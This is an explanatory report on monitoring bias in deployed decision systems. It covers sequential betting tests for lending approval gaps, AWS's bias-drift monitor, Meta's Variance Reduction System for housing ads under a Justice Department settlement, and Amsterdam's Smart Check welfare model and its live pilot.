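If the bank is fair, gains and losses are equally likely, so no stake makes money on average. Suppose the sceptic stops on reaching a wealth of 20. If that happened at more than one fair bank in 20, the average wealth across all fair banks would exceed the starting wealth of 1, which is impossible when no stake makes money on average. The chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 5%, however often anyone checks. In general, the alarm sounds when wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the probability of a false alarm allowed over the monitor's whole life.

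Now suppose the bank approves 60% of group A and 50% of group B. In 30% of pairs it approves only the applicant from group A ($0.6 \times 0.5$), and in 20% only the one from group B ($0.4 \times 0.5$). The logarithm of wealth grows on average by

$$0.3\ln(1+\lambda) + 0.2\ln(1-\lambda)$$

per pair. This is largest at $\lambda = 0.2$, where it equals about 0.01. Since $\ln 20$ is about 3, wealth should reach 20 after roughly 300 pairs. In 300 typical pairs the sceptic wins 90 times and loses 60 times, and $1.2^{90} \times 0.8^{60}$ is indeed about 20. The actual number varies a lot with luck.

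If group B makes up 5% of applicants, collecting 300 pairs takes 6,000 applications. The method also accepts batches, so the sceptic can roughly halve that number by comparing each applicant from group B with the average for the 19 from group A who applied around the same time.

In practice nobody knows the best stake in advance. Chugg and colleagues start at zero and adjust the stake after each pair according to the earlier results, keeping it between −0.5 and 0.5. A negative stake is a bet that the bank favours group B. Learning the stake costs some time, but they prove that the expected number of pairs $\tau$ is limited, up to a constant factor, by

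$$E[\tau] \lesssim \frac{1}{\Delta^2}\ln\frac{1}{\Delta^2\alpha}$$

where $\Delta$ is the true gap. No method can improve on this by much more than the extra factor inside the logarithm.

Detecting a gap can take less data than measuring it because detection has to rule out only one value, zero. The further the true gap is from zero, the less data detection needs. If the bank approved 60% of group A and 20% of group B, a bet with a stake of 0.5 would trigger the alarm after about 20 pairs. Measuring that gap to within 5 points with Hoeffding's inequality takes as many decisions as measuring a small gap. The bet also needs less data when the scores vary less than they could, while Hoeffding's inequality always allows for the worst case. An interval that holds at all times could also serve as an alarm, sounding when it excludes zero, but by the formula of Henzinger and colleagues it would need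 about 3,700 pairs to detect the 10-point gap.

However, an alarm gives little information about the size of the gap. Even a 1-point gap would set it off after about 30,000 pairs, which a large bank may reach within months. Chugg and colleagues therefore let the operator tolerate gaps up to some $\epsilon$. The sceptic divides the starting wealth between two bets, one that group A's rate is higher by more than $\epsilon$ and one that group B's is. With a tolerance of 5 points, detecting the 10-point gap takes about 1,460 pairs even with the best stake, nearly five times as many as without a tolerance.

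Checking many parts of a bank also takes longer. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) applies the same kind of betting test to each of several data streams. If a bank ran a separate 5% test for each of 20 fair branches, it could get up to one false alarm on average. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, it could raise the alarm level for each branch from 20 to 400. Because $\ln 400$ is twice $\ln 20$, each branch would need about twice as many pairs.

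### Monitors that use one time window at a time

A monitor that averages over all past decisions reacts slowly to change. Suppose a bank is fair for 10,000 pairs and then develops a 10-point gap. After another 10,000 pairs, the average gap is only 5 points. Many deployed monitors therefore use only recent decisions.

Amazon's bias-drift monitor is a commercial example. AWS's *Bias drift for models in production* describes a customer who allows an approval gap of up to 10 points in either direction and checks it every two days, using only the decisions from those two days. Because a small sample can show a large gap by chance, the monitor resamples those decisions to build a confidence interval. It sends an alert only if the whole interval lies outside the allowed range.

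In *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2022) tested this rule on census records with a gap of 19.9 points, varying the allowed range and repeating each check 100 times. With about 2,000 records, the rule was almost always right. With about 200, it was right more than 80% of the time when the limit was 0 or 21.9 points, and slightly less often when it was 10.9 points. On this basis they set the resampling to 200 records and five rounds. Five rounds seems too few, because when the gap was within the limit, accuracy became near-perfect with more data at every setting except five rounds.

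The confidence interval makes each check more reliable, but it doesn't correct for the number of checks. Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from each group in every two-day window, and the software uses a 95% interval. If the true gap is exactly 10 points, the most allowed, about 2.5% of windows will trigger an alert, or four or five a year. If the gap is 12 points, there will be about nine alerts a year. An operator would struggle to tell these two situations apart. A betting test with the same tolerance would need about 9,000 pairs, or six months, to detect the 12-point gap, but would have at most a 5% chance of ever raising an alarm if the gap were 10 points.

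Amazon's monitor closed to new customers on July 30, 2026, according to AWS's *CloudWatch Metrics for Bias Drift Analysis*. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* says existing customers can continue to use it, but the company plans no new features. Clarify, the part that computes the bias measures, closed to new customers on the same day, according to AWS's *Clarify availability change*.

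As a replacement, AWS suggests open-source software that customers adapt themselves. The software computes each group's approval and error rates on a schedule and sends an alert when a gap crosses a threshold that the customer sets. The instructions for this check don't include a confidence interval, so a team that followed them exactly would make the noisy comparison that Amazon designed its own monitor to avoid.

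FairCanary, a research system (Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson, 2022), checks the model's scores instead of its final decisions. It sorts each group's scores from lowest to highest and divides them into equal bins, such as tenths. It then compares the average score in group A's lowest tenth with the average in group B's, and so on up to the highest tenth. It repeats this periodically and alerts the developers when a difference crosses a threshold they have set.

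FairCanary's comparison of average scores within each tenth of the groups can reveal a problem that approval rates miss. In an example from Ghosh and colleagues, two groups receive the favourable decision at the same rate of about 95% with one cut-off, but a slightly different cut-off would give rates of 60% and 90%. A monitor of approval rates would detect nothing until somebody moved the cut-off. FairCanary also doesn't need repayment data. But dividing a small group into tenths leaves few people in each. If a window contains 100 applicants from group B, each average is based on ten scores, so chance differences will be larger than for the group as a whole.

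A betting test can also handle change without a window. Chugg and colleagues prove that if a fair model becomes unfair and stays that way, their test needs about as many pairs after the change to detect the bias as it would if the model had been unfair from the start. They tested this on the census data by replacing a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. The betting test's false alarm rate stayed within the permitted limit, while that of the corrected batch tests sometimes exceeded 10%. A betting test may still miss a temporary gap if the gap closes before wealth reaches the alarm level. A window that happens to cover those days has a better chance of catching it.

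### When decisions change the applicants

Lending decisions can change who applies next and how creditworthy they are. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* considers a bank that approves eligible people at the same rate in both groups. If one group starts with lower credit scores, this policy may lead the bank to lend to more people in that group who are likely to default. Each default lowers the borrower's score, so the group's average falls and the gap between the groups grows. A monitor of the approval rates among eligible people would not detect this problem, because those rates stay equal.

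The paper's monitor therefore tracks the current difference in average credit scores. Loans change these scores, so older observations go out of date. Instead of discarding them, the monitor updates them with a "change function", a rule for how much each event shifts a group's average. In the paper's example, a repayment raises the borrower's score by one point and a default lowers it by one. In a group of 1,000 people, 30 repayments and 50 defaults would lower the average by 0.02 points. This doesn't require knowledge of the bank's lending policy or of how likely people are to repay.

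The monitor's operator must get the change function right, though, which is difficult outside a simulation. The tests used simulated borrowers, for whom the function was known exactly. Real credit scores don't move by one point per loan, and other lenders' decisions affect them too. The paper also assumes that repayment happens immediately after the decision, while a real bank may wait years for it.

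Some such assumption is unavoidable. Cano and colleagues show that no monitor can estimate a long-run rate without some limit on how the system may change. A bank that has treated both groups equally for ten years could start rejecting everyone in group B tomorrow, and its past decisions would not rule that out.

Feedback can also make a monitor's results look better than they should. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* describes voice assistants that work less well for non-native speakers. If these users give up on the service, it collects even less data about them and the bias gets worse. Something similar could happen in lending. Suppose a bank approves 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 40 of 100 from group B. If 30 of the people it would reject in group B stop applying, the bank approves 40 of 70, or 57%, and the approval gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 3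 without any additional loans to group B. A monitor that also tracked the number of applicants from each group would show that fewer people from group B were applying.

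## Meta's housing ads: monitoring groups that are not recorded

Meta, which runs Facebook and Instagram, asks users for their sex but has no record of their race. But a lawsuit required it to measure the racial make-up of the audience for its housing ads from January 2023.

Advertisers on Facebook choose whom they want to reach, but Meta's software picks which of those people see the ad. An ad aimed at everyone in a city can therefore be shown mostly to men. The US Justice Department sued Meta over this in June 2022 under the Fair Housing Act, which prohibits housing discrimination. According to the Justice Department's summary of *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the complaint alleged that the algorithms relied partly on protected characteristics when choosing who received housing ads. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled within days. It paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum at the time,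 and stopped offering housing advertisers a tool called Special Ad Audience, which found people who behaved online like an advertiser's existing customers. It also agreed to build a system to reduce disparities in who saw housing ads. The Justice Department said this was the first time a court would oversee Meta's ad targeting and delivery.

Meta called the result the Variance Reduction System. The monitors of court scores and loans only warn an operator, but this system also uses its measurements to change who sees an ad while the ad is still running.

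### Measuring the gap for one ad

The system compares two audiences for each ad. The eligible audience is everyone who matches the advertiser's criteria and has recently used Meta's platforms. The actual audience is everyone who sees the ad. The system measures both in impressions, or single showings, so a person who sees an ad three times counts three times.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, set out the calculation. A group's eligible ratio $e_g$ is its share of the impressions that the whole eligible audience received over the past 30 days. Its delivery ratio $d_g$ is its share of the impressions of this particular ad. The ad's variance, which has nothing to do with variance in statistics, is

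$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_g |e_g - d_g|$$

Suppose the eligible audience is half men and half women, but 40% of the ad's impressions go to men and 60% to women. The variance is $\frac{1}{2}(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1$, so moving 10% of all impressions from women to men would close the gap. A variance of zero means demographic parity in impressions.

For race, the sum runs over four groups: Black, Hispanic, white and other. A single total can hide what happens to a small group. If Black people make up 5% of the eligible audience and the ad reaches none of them, the variance can be as low as 5%, which meets even the stricter of the settlement's two thresholds.

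Accounts of the baseline also differ. Imana and colleagues describe it as counting past impressions of all ads, while *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), by Guidehouse, the consultancy that checked Meta's compliance, describes it as counting only those of housing ads. Suppose women make up half of the people an advertiser wants to reach but received 40% of last month's housing ads. Under Guidehouse's description, the baseline for women is 40%, and a new ad that also delivers 40% of its impressions to women has a variance of zero. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, argues that fairness goals should not depend on earlier ad delivery, which would rule out such a baseline.

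### Correcting the gap while the ad runs

The system shows the first batch of impressions without adjusting the ad's bids, counts how many went to each group, and then starts adjusting. It measures again after each further batch. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) gives the example of a batch of 15 impressions. At that size, the system would have 1,000 chances to change its approach for an ad with 15,000 impressions, but only ten for an ad with 150.

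The adjustment works through the auction that Meta holds whenever it has space for an ad. Each ad's total value is the advertiser's bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the user will respond, plus a score for the ad's quality. The ad with the highest total wins. For example, a housing ad with a bid of 10, a 2% chance of a response and a quality score of 0.05 has a total of 0.25, so it loses to an ad with 0.28. Multiplying the bid by 1.3 raises the total to 0.31, and the housing ad wins.

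To choose the multiplier, the system needs to predict whether showing the ad to this user would narrow the gap. It receives a numerical summary of the user's behaviour on the platform and a measurement of which groups have seen the ad too rarely, but not the user's sex or estimated race. Meta removes sex and similar features from the data behind the summary but concedes that the summary probably still correlates with them. The method depends on this correlation, because a summary unrelated to sex could not help to close a gap between men and women, although similar proxies may have helped to create the gap.

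*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-week live test by Meta's engineers. Raising bids for under-served groups reduced the share of ads with a variance above 10% by 54% for gender and 30% for race. A second version also lowered bids for over-served groups, and the reductions grew to 76% and 54%. The engineers set the increase to lift an ad to the top of the auction about 40% of the time and the decrease to drop it to the bottom about 85% of the time, so the second version was more effective at withholding an ad than at winning it extra viewers.

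The system responds to every gap the same way, whatever its cause. Besides demographic patterns, Meta lists competition from other advertisers, surges in traffic and chance as possible causes, and says they are hard to tell apart. Responding to them all alike is acceptable if the aim is an even audience, but it means that the size of the correction is not evidence of how biased the delivery algorithm was.

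### Estimating race from a surname and a postcode

To count impressions by race, Meta uses Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, a method from the research organisation RAND that relies on public US census data. It starts with the racial make-up of people who have a given surname and then updates this using the person's postcode:

$$P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname, postcode}) \propto P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname}) \times P(\text{postcode} \mid \text{race})$$

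Suppose 55% of people with a certain surname are white, 40% are Black and 5% belong to other groups. One of them lives in a postcode where a Black person from anywhere in the country is three times as likely to live as a white person or a member of another group. The weights are 55 for white, $40 \times 3 = 120$ for Black and 5 for other, so the probability that this person is Black is 120/180, or 67%.

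Meta counts a person as belonging to a group if the probability exceeds 50%, so this person counts as Black. Everyone else with the same surname and postcode also counts as Black, although about a third of them are not. If the postcode's share of the Black population were only 1.3 times as large, the probabilities would be 49% white and 46% Black. The system would then treat the person's race as unknown and leave their impressions out of the calculation.

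These errors can make a gap look smaller than it is. Suppose half of the eligible audience is Black and half is white, 40% of an ad's impressions go to Black people, and the method misclassifies 20% of each group at random. The estimated Black share of impressions is $0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.44$. The measured variance is 6%, although the true variance is 10%.

They can also make a gap look larger if the cause of the errors also affects who sees the ad. Suppose half of the audience lives in an area where 80% of people are Black and half in an area where 80% are white, and the method labels everyone with their area's majority race. If 60% of the impressions go to the first area, and race makes no difference to who sees the ad within either area, the measured variance is 10%. But the true Black share is $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.56$, so the true variance is 6%. More data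 would not correct either error, unlike the sampling error in a small set of loan decisions.

A higher cut-off means fewer misclassified people but more unknown ones. Guidehouse tested the effect on invented users and ads by measuring coverage, the share of ads whose variance is at or below a threshold. Coverage at the 5% threshold was 54.2% with a cut-off of 50%, but 12.9% with a cut-off of 60%. Guidehouse had generated the impressions at random, so the larger variances at 60% are not evidence of discrimination. They probably arose because each ad had fewer classified viewers, which left more room for chance. Guidehouse accepted Meta's 50% cut-off as common practice, but a coverage figure is hard to interpret without knowing the cut-off used.

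### Noise that protects privacy

Meta adds random noise to its counts so that nobody can work out an individual's estimated race from them. This technique, called differential privacy, makes the result nearly the same whether or not any one person is in the data. Imana and colleagues question the need for it because BISG is public, so anyone who knows a person's surname and postcode can make the same estimate.

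The system adds new noise to every batch. After $N$ batches, the total noise is typically $\sqrt{N}$ times as large as after one batch, while the number of impressions is $N$ times as large. Measurements are therefore much less reliable for ads with few impressions. Suppose each batch has 15 impressions and the noise in a group's count is typically about 3. After ten batches the noise is about 9.5 in 150 impressions, or 6%. After 1,000 batches it is about 95 in 15,000, or 0.6%. The real figures could differ, because Meta hasn't published its batch size or the strength of its privacy guarantee.

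Noise tends to raise the measured variance because the formula ignores the direction of a gap. If the true gap between men and women is zero, an error of 4 points in either direction gives a variance of 4%. If the true variance is 8%, the same error gives 4% or 12%, which averages 8%. The ads with the fairest delivery are therefore the most likely to look less fair than they are.

Guidehouse measured this effect on its invented data. It calculated each ad's variance without noise, while Meta processed the same data 30 times with noise. The average variance was 5.0% without noise and 6.7% with it. Coverage at the 5% threshold fell from 54.2% to 32.9%, and at the 10% threshold from 96.0% to 85.3%. The drop at 5% was large partly because 31% of the ads had a variance within one percentage point of that threshold. For one ad, the measured variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3% across the 30 runs,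 although the impressions were the same each time.

On average, the noise makes it harder for Meta to meet its targets, and Meta's own tests on real housing ads suggested the same. But the noise also makes the results harder to check. Imana and colleagues point out that if an outsider found a discrepancy, Meta could attribute it to noise, and the outsider could not rule this out.

### What the first review verified

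The settlement set targets for coverage and made them stricter over the course of 2023. Guidehouse's first review covered January 10 to April 30 of that year. For ads with at least 300 impressions, the results were:

| Variance threshold | Target for April 30, 2023 | Coverage achieved | Target from December 31, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 80.6% | 87.6% | 90.2% |
| Sex, 5% | 68.5% | 78.1% | 78.3% |
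| Estimated race, 10% | 69.7% | 75.6% | 80.1% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 48.5% | 52.1% | 56.8% |

Meta met all four targets, as well as four slightly higher ones for ads with more than 1,000 impressions. None of its results would have met the targets that applied from the end of the year. Although Meta met its targets, nearly half of the ads had a racial variance above 5%, and almost a quarter had one above 10%. Some of this variance comes from privacy noise or chance, since even a neutral ad with 300 impressions would exceed the 5% threshold for sex about one time in twelve.

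Guidehouse's coverage figures matched Meta's exactly, but this mainly confirms the arithmetic, because Guidehouse worked from per-ad totals that Meta supplied. Data on individual users was not available, so Guidehouse could test Meta's method on invented users but could not check whether the real totals were right. Meta had proposed Guidehouse for the job and paid for it, with the Justice Department's consent. Imana and colleagues note that Guidehouse ran no test ads and received no information about costs, and they set out to fill both gaps.

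### The same ad with and without the system

Imana and colleagues bought ads as ordinary customers and ran each one twice, once labelled as a housing ad and once without the label. The label turns on the Variance Reduction System. Meta may reject a housing ad that lacks the label, so the researchers used six ads for other things: a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They tested each ad for race and for gender on three audiences, which gave 36 pairs. Every ad had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours.

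The researchers drew the audiences from North Carolina's public voter records, which include race. Each audience list had 30,000 people, divided equally between Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Meta reports the region where people saw an ad but not their race, so for the race tests the researchers took Black voters from some regions and white voters from others. They could then tell a viewer's race from the region, without using BISG.

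Without the system, the racial variance exceeded 10% in all 18 pairs. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The system had a smaller effect on gender variance, which was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs without it.

Imana and colleagues didn't know Meta's baseline, so they estimated it as the average delivery of the ads with the system switched on. This favours the system, because it assumes those ads were on target. But a separate check supports their estimate of 42% Black. Meta could match more of the white voters than of the Black voters to user accounts, and the matched audiences were about 43% Black.

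According to its 2023 paper, Meta also removed features linked to protected characteristics from the models that deliver housing, employment and credit ads, and this alone could have changed who saw the ads with the housing label. A further test suggests that it was not the main cause. Imana and colleagues ran the hair product ad with employment and credit labels, since Meta had voluntarily extended the system to those types of ad. Black people received 55–60% of the impressions, compared with 60–65% without a label and 43–44% with the housing label. If removing features were the main cause, all three labels should have lowered Black people's share by about the same amount. The result also suggests that Meta applied the system much more weakly where no court required it, although the test used only one ad and three audiences.

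Ads with the housing label were delivered more fairly, but they reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12% more. Imana and colleagues attribute these changes in reach and cost to the Variance Reduction System, but the evidence for this is weaker. Removing features could also have made the ads less efficient, and Imana and colleagues report no cost comparison for the employment and credit labels that would separate the two explanations.

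### Meeting the targets without helping anyone

Imana and colleagues also argue that Meta could comply with the settlement without improving anyone's access to housing ads. One reason is that the settlement uses the number of impressions instead of the number of people who see an ad. If an ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, men and women each account for half the impressions, so the variance from an evenly split baseline is zero.

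Another is levelling down, which means achieving equality by making the better-off group worse off. Suppose an ad would reach 600 men and 400 women from groups of equal size. Reaching 200 more women or 200 fewer men would close the gap, and the settlement allows either. In four of six tests with the hair product ad, both groups compared saw the ad less often when the system was on.

The third criticism is that every ad counts equally towards coverage, whether it has a thousand impressions or a million. Meta could therefore apply the system only to small advertisers. Imana and colleagues estimated the effect using 32,867 political ads, assuming that spending on housing ads follows a similar pattern. A target of 81% lets Meta ignore 19% of ads, and if those were the largest ads, about 79% of all impressions would go uncorrected.

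They offer no evidence that Meta does this, and there is some reason to doubt it. Meta expected the system to work better on large ads, which give it more chances to adjust. In Guidehouse's first review, coverage was slightly higher for ads with more than 1,000 impressions than for all ads with at least 300. But both figures count ads rather than impressions, so neither would reveal special treatment for the few largest. Imana and colleagues propose separate targets for different sizes of ad, which would close this loophole.

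Ebadolahi adds that the system covers only race and gender, not disability or national origin, and does not check combinations of the two. An ad shown only to Black men and white women could have zero variance for both race and gender without reaching any Black women.

As an alternative, Imana and colleagues tried splitting the budget. They ran four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared them with a single $20 campaign under Meta's system. In most of the 36 comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in every group and cost less per person. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions, but the result shows that an audience can be made fairer without making it smaller.

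Housing advertisers could not do this themselves. They can't select a gender under Meta's rules for such ads (*Special Ad Categories*, as of May 2026), and most advertisers don't know their audience's race. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could split the budget for them, using the estimates it already makes. But Meta would then have to assign a race to individual users and choose their ads on that basis, which it designed the current system to avoid.

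Their paper contains no reply from Meta, but Meta argued in an earlier paper that changing an ad's priority in the auction doesn't necessarily change the price, which also depends on the competing ads. The experiments suggest that the cost per person did go up in practice. Meta also questioned whether an even audience is the right goal when one group is less interested in an ad, because showing it to them may displace ads they would find more useful. That argument is stronger for jobs in a particular trade than for housing, which nearly everyone needs. It is also hard to test, since Meta infers people's interests from behaviour that past discrimination may have shaped.

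### After court oversight

In January 2023, the Justice Department announced that court oversight would run through June 27, 2026. The settlement required Meta to meet the coverage targets only until then. *Introducing Graph API v26.0 and Marketing API v26.0* (Farah and Jain, 2026) shows that Meta still treated housing as a special category with its own rules a month after that date. Meta also kept its automated audience selection on by default for housing ads that use standard settings. The announcement doesn't mention the Variance Reduction System, so it's unclear whether Meta still uses it. Unless the court extended the settlement, Meta was free to switch the system off.

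Federal policy had also changed by then. Under the disparate-impact doctrine, a practice can be illegal if it harms one group disproportionately without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended to discriminate. A gap in who sees a housing ad is the kind of evidence used to start such a case. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules and to review existing court judgments that relied on the doctrine. The order can't repeal the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Act allows disparate-impact claims, so private organisations can still sue.

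But they have fewer resources to do so. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026), the administration's attempts to cut funding forced some local fair-housing groups to close temporarily and most to reduce their services. Together with the Justice Department, these groups handled 20,805 complaints in 2025, down from 24,001 in 2024. The Alliance, which reached its own settlement with Facebook over housing ads in 2019, doesn't take the drop as a sign that discrimination has become rarer.

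Outsiders can still test Meta's ads without its cooperation. The paired-ad experiment needs only an advertiser's account, public voter records and $40 per pair. If the housing label no longer affected who saw the ads, it would probably mean that Meta had switched the system off.

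## Amsterdam's welfare check: bias found in a live pilot

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications its staff should investigate. The city tested the model for bias before launch, corrected some of what it found, and measured the bias again on real applicants in 2023. Such evidence is rare because, as Galdón-Clavell points out, few public-sector systems have been independently evaluated after launch.

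Three newsrooms investigated the project together. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains their data analysis, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reprints the main article from MIT Technology Review. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so city staff ran tests the reporters designed and gave them totals for each group. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier figures, but the conclusions stayed the same.

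### How Smart Check chose applications

A caseworker in Amsterdam reads each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check was meant to take over the first selection, so that the city would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to keep people out of debt rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible, since anyone who receives too much has to pay back the excess.

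The model was an explainable boosting machine, which lets staff see how much each feature adds to a score. It used 15 features, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

The training data consisted of 3,400 past investigations, so labels existed only for people already chosen for investigation. The labels recorded what city staff had concluded, and the city admitted that this labelling was open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. The model therefore learned to tell suspicious cases apart from one another, with few examples of the ordinary applications that make up most of the workload.

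### Sharing out the wrong flags

Amsterdam wanted each group to bear the same burden of mistaken investigations. It chose a measure called the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group. If $p$ is the share of a group whose applications deserve investigation, then

$$\text{false positive share} = (1-p) \times \text{false positive rate}$$

Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original model:

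| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| False positive share: wrongly flagged, among everyone | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| False positive rate: wrongly flagged, among those with nothing to investigate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| False discovery rate: wrong flags, among all flags | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the last suggests bias against Dutch applicants. The COMPAS dispute involved the same kind of conflict. The city rejected the false discovery rate because it thought the measure focused too narrowly on efficiency.

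The city's chosen measure, the false positive share, is easier to calculate in live use than the false positive rate. A monitor can calculate the share from the size of each group and the outcomes of flagged cases. The rate also requires the number of unflagged people who had nothing wrong with their applications, and the city doesn't normally investigate unflagged people.

But honest applicants in two groups can face different risks even when the same share of each group is wrongly flagged. Suppose 60% of group A's applications deserve investigation and the model wrongly flags half of the rest, which is 20% of the group. If only 20% of group B's applications deserve investigation and the model wrongly flags a quarter of the rest, that is also 20%. The groups would be equal by the city's measure, although an honest applicant in group A would be twice as likely to be flagged.

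### Correcting the model before launch

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

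The city then tested its caseworkers for bias in the same way. They showed the opposite pattern, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often.

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. Investigation-worthy cases counted for less if the person had a non-Western nationality and for more if they had a Western one. For cases with nothing to investigate, it did the reverse. A common version of this technique gives each case the weight

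$$w = \frac{P(\text{group}) \times P(\text{label})}{P(\text{group and label})}$$

Suppose the data contains 100 people from each group, and 60 non-Western and 40 Western cases are labelled as worth investigating. The 60 cases each get a weight of $0.5 \times 0.5 / 0.3$, or 0.83, and the 40 cases each get a weight of 1.25. Each group's labelled cases now count as 50, so nationality no longer predicts the label. But reweighting doesn't correct any individual label. If a caseworker wrongly marked a non-Western person as suspicious, the model still learns from that mistake, though with less weight.

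After reweighting, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants were almost the same. The city did not try to correct other gaps, and men were as likely to be wrongly flagged as before. The gap grew for full-time parents, whose false positive rate was already higher than that of other applicants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model could still be unfair to people with particular combinations of characteristics, such as women with a migration background.

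The city decided to continue because of these results. In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the national Algorithm Register, it described the model as better than staff at picking applications to investigate, and as treating groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. It also promised close monitoring during the pilot.

### The live pilot

The pilot ran from April to August 2023, according to *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* (Çapkurt, 2025), a legal analysis that draws on the city's final evaluation. Lighthouse Reports says it started in June. The model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408 (26%). The application form disclosed the use of the model and let applicants opt out, but none did.

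A staff member used a checklist to review each flagged application before deciding whether to pass it to an enforcement specialist. A wrongly flagged person might therefore never have been investigated, but would still be included in the false positive share.

In the pilot, the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The reporters found a further gap for applicants with children, which the city had not checked. For sex and nationality, the results changed as follows:

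| | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, before launch | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, before launch | Roughly equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live | Dutch | Women |

Only the gap between men and women changed direction within the same version of the model. The nationality gap reversed only when compared with the original model, which the city never used live. The reweighted version went from almost no nationality gap to one against Dutch applicants.

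Accounts of the model's accuracy conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly increased the number of investigations and was hardly more likely than the old process to identify applications that deserved investigation. But according to Çapkurt, the city's evaluation concluded that the model selected such applications more effectively than caseworkers did. A project summary on openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, also describes better performance and fewer false positives.

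The accounts may use counts from different stages. If the checklist removed many of the wrong flags, the model could have flagged too many people even though the whole process led to fewer needless investigations. The comparison with caseworkers is also weaker than it sounds. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing the same applications, but according to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced the old selection process. Çapkurt's description suggests that staff reviewed what the model had flagged rather than making their own selection from all 1,582 applications. For a fair comparison, caseworkers would have had to select applications without knowing the model's scores.

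### Why the results changed

The training data can explain the large number of flags. Over half of its cases were investigation-worthy, and a model trained on such data will tend to overestimate risk in a population where far fewer are. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low and that raising it could easily have fixed the excess flags. But a low threshold doesn't explain why the model wrongly flagged different groups.

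The gap between men and women could well be due to chance. Suppose half of the 408 flags were wrong and half of the applicants were women. A difference of 22% would mean about 110 wrongly flagged women and 90 wrongly flagged men. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in eight, or about one time in 18 if 300 flags were wrong. The reporters compared groups by sex, age, nationality and parenthood, which makes it more likely that at least one gap arose by chance. Chance may be a less likely explanation for the nationality gap, which they describe as substantial.

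The live applicants also differed from the people in the training data, but a lower base rate alone would probably have caused non-Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged more often, whereas the pilot found that Dutch applicants were. The figures for the original model imply that about 40% of non-Dutch and 53% of Dutch people in the training data had nothing to investigate. For both groups to have the same false positive share (wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group), the false positive rate would have to be 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch people. If those rates had stayed the same in a live population where the groups had similar base rates, non-Dutch applicants would have been wrongly flagged 1.3 times as often as Dutch applicants.

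A change in who applied could still be the cause. Applicants in 2023 may have had different assets, housing or benefit histories from those in 2021 and early 2022, when the pandemic still affected work. The city could check this without new investigations by comparing the 15 features across the two periods.

Reweighting may also have overcorrected. It could have made the model less likely to flag applications with features common among non-Western applicants, and more likely to flag those with features common among Western ones, by an amount that suited the test data but not the live applicants. Running the original model on the pilot applications would help distinguish this from a change in the population. If the original model also wrongly flagged Dutch people more often, reweighting could not be the whole cause. But this test would be incomplete, because some applications that only the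 original model flagged would have no investigation result.

The labels are a harder problem, because people decide which flags were wrong. Suppose the model flags 100 non-Dutch people, and 50 of them have nothing to investigate. If a biased reviewer decides that ten of those 50 deserve investigation anyway, the records will show 40 wrong flags instead of 50, and the model will look fairer to non-Dutch people than it is.

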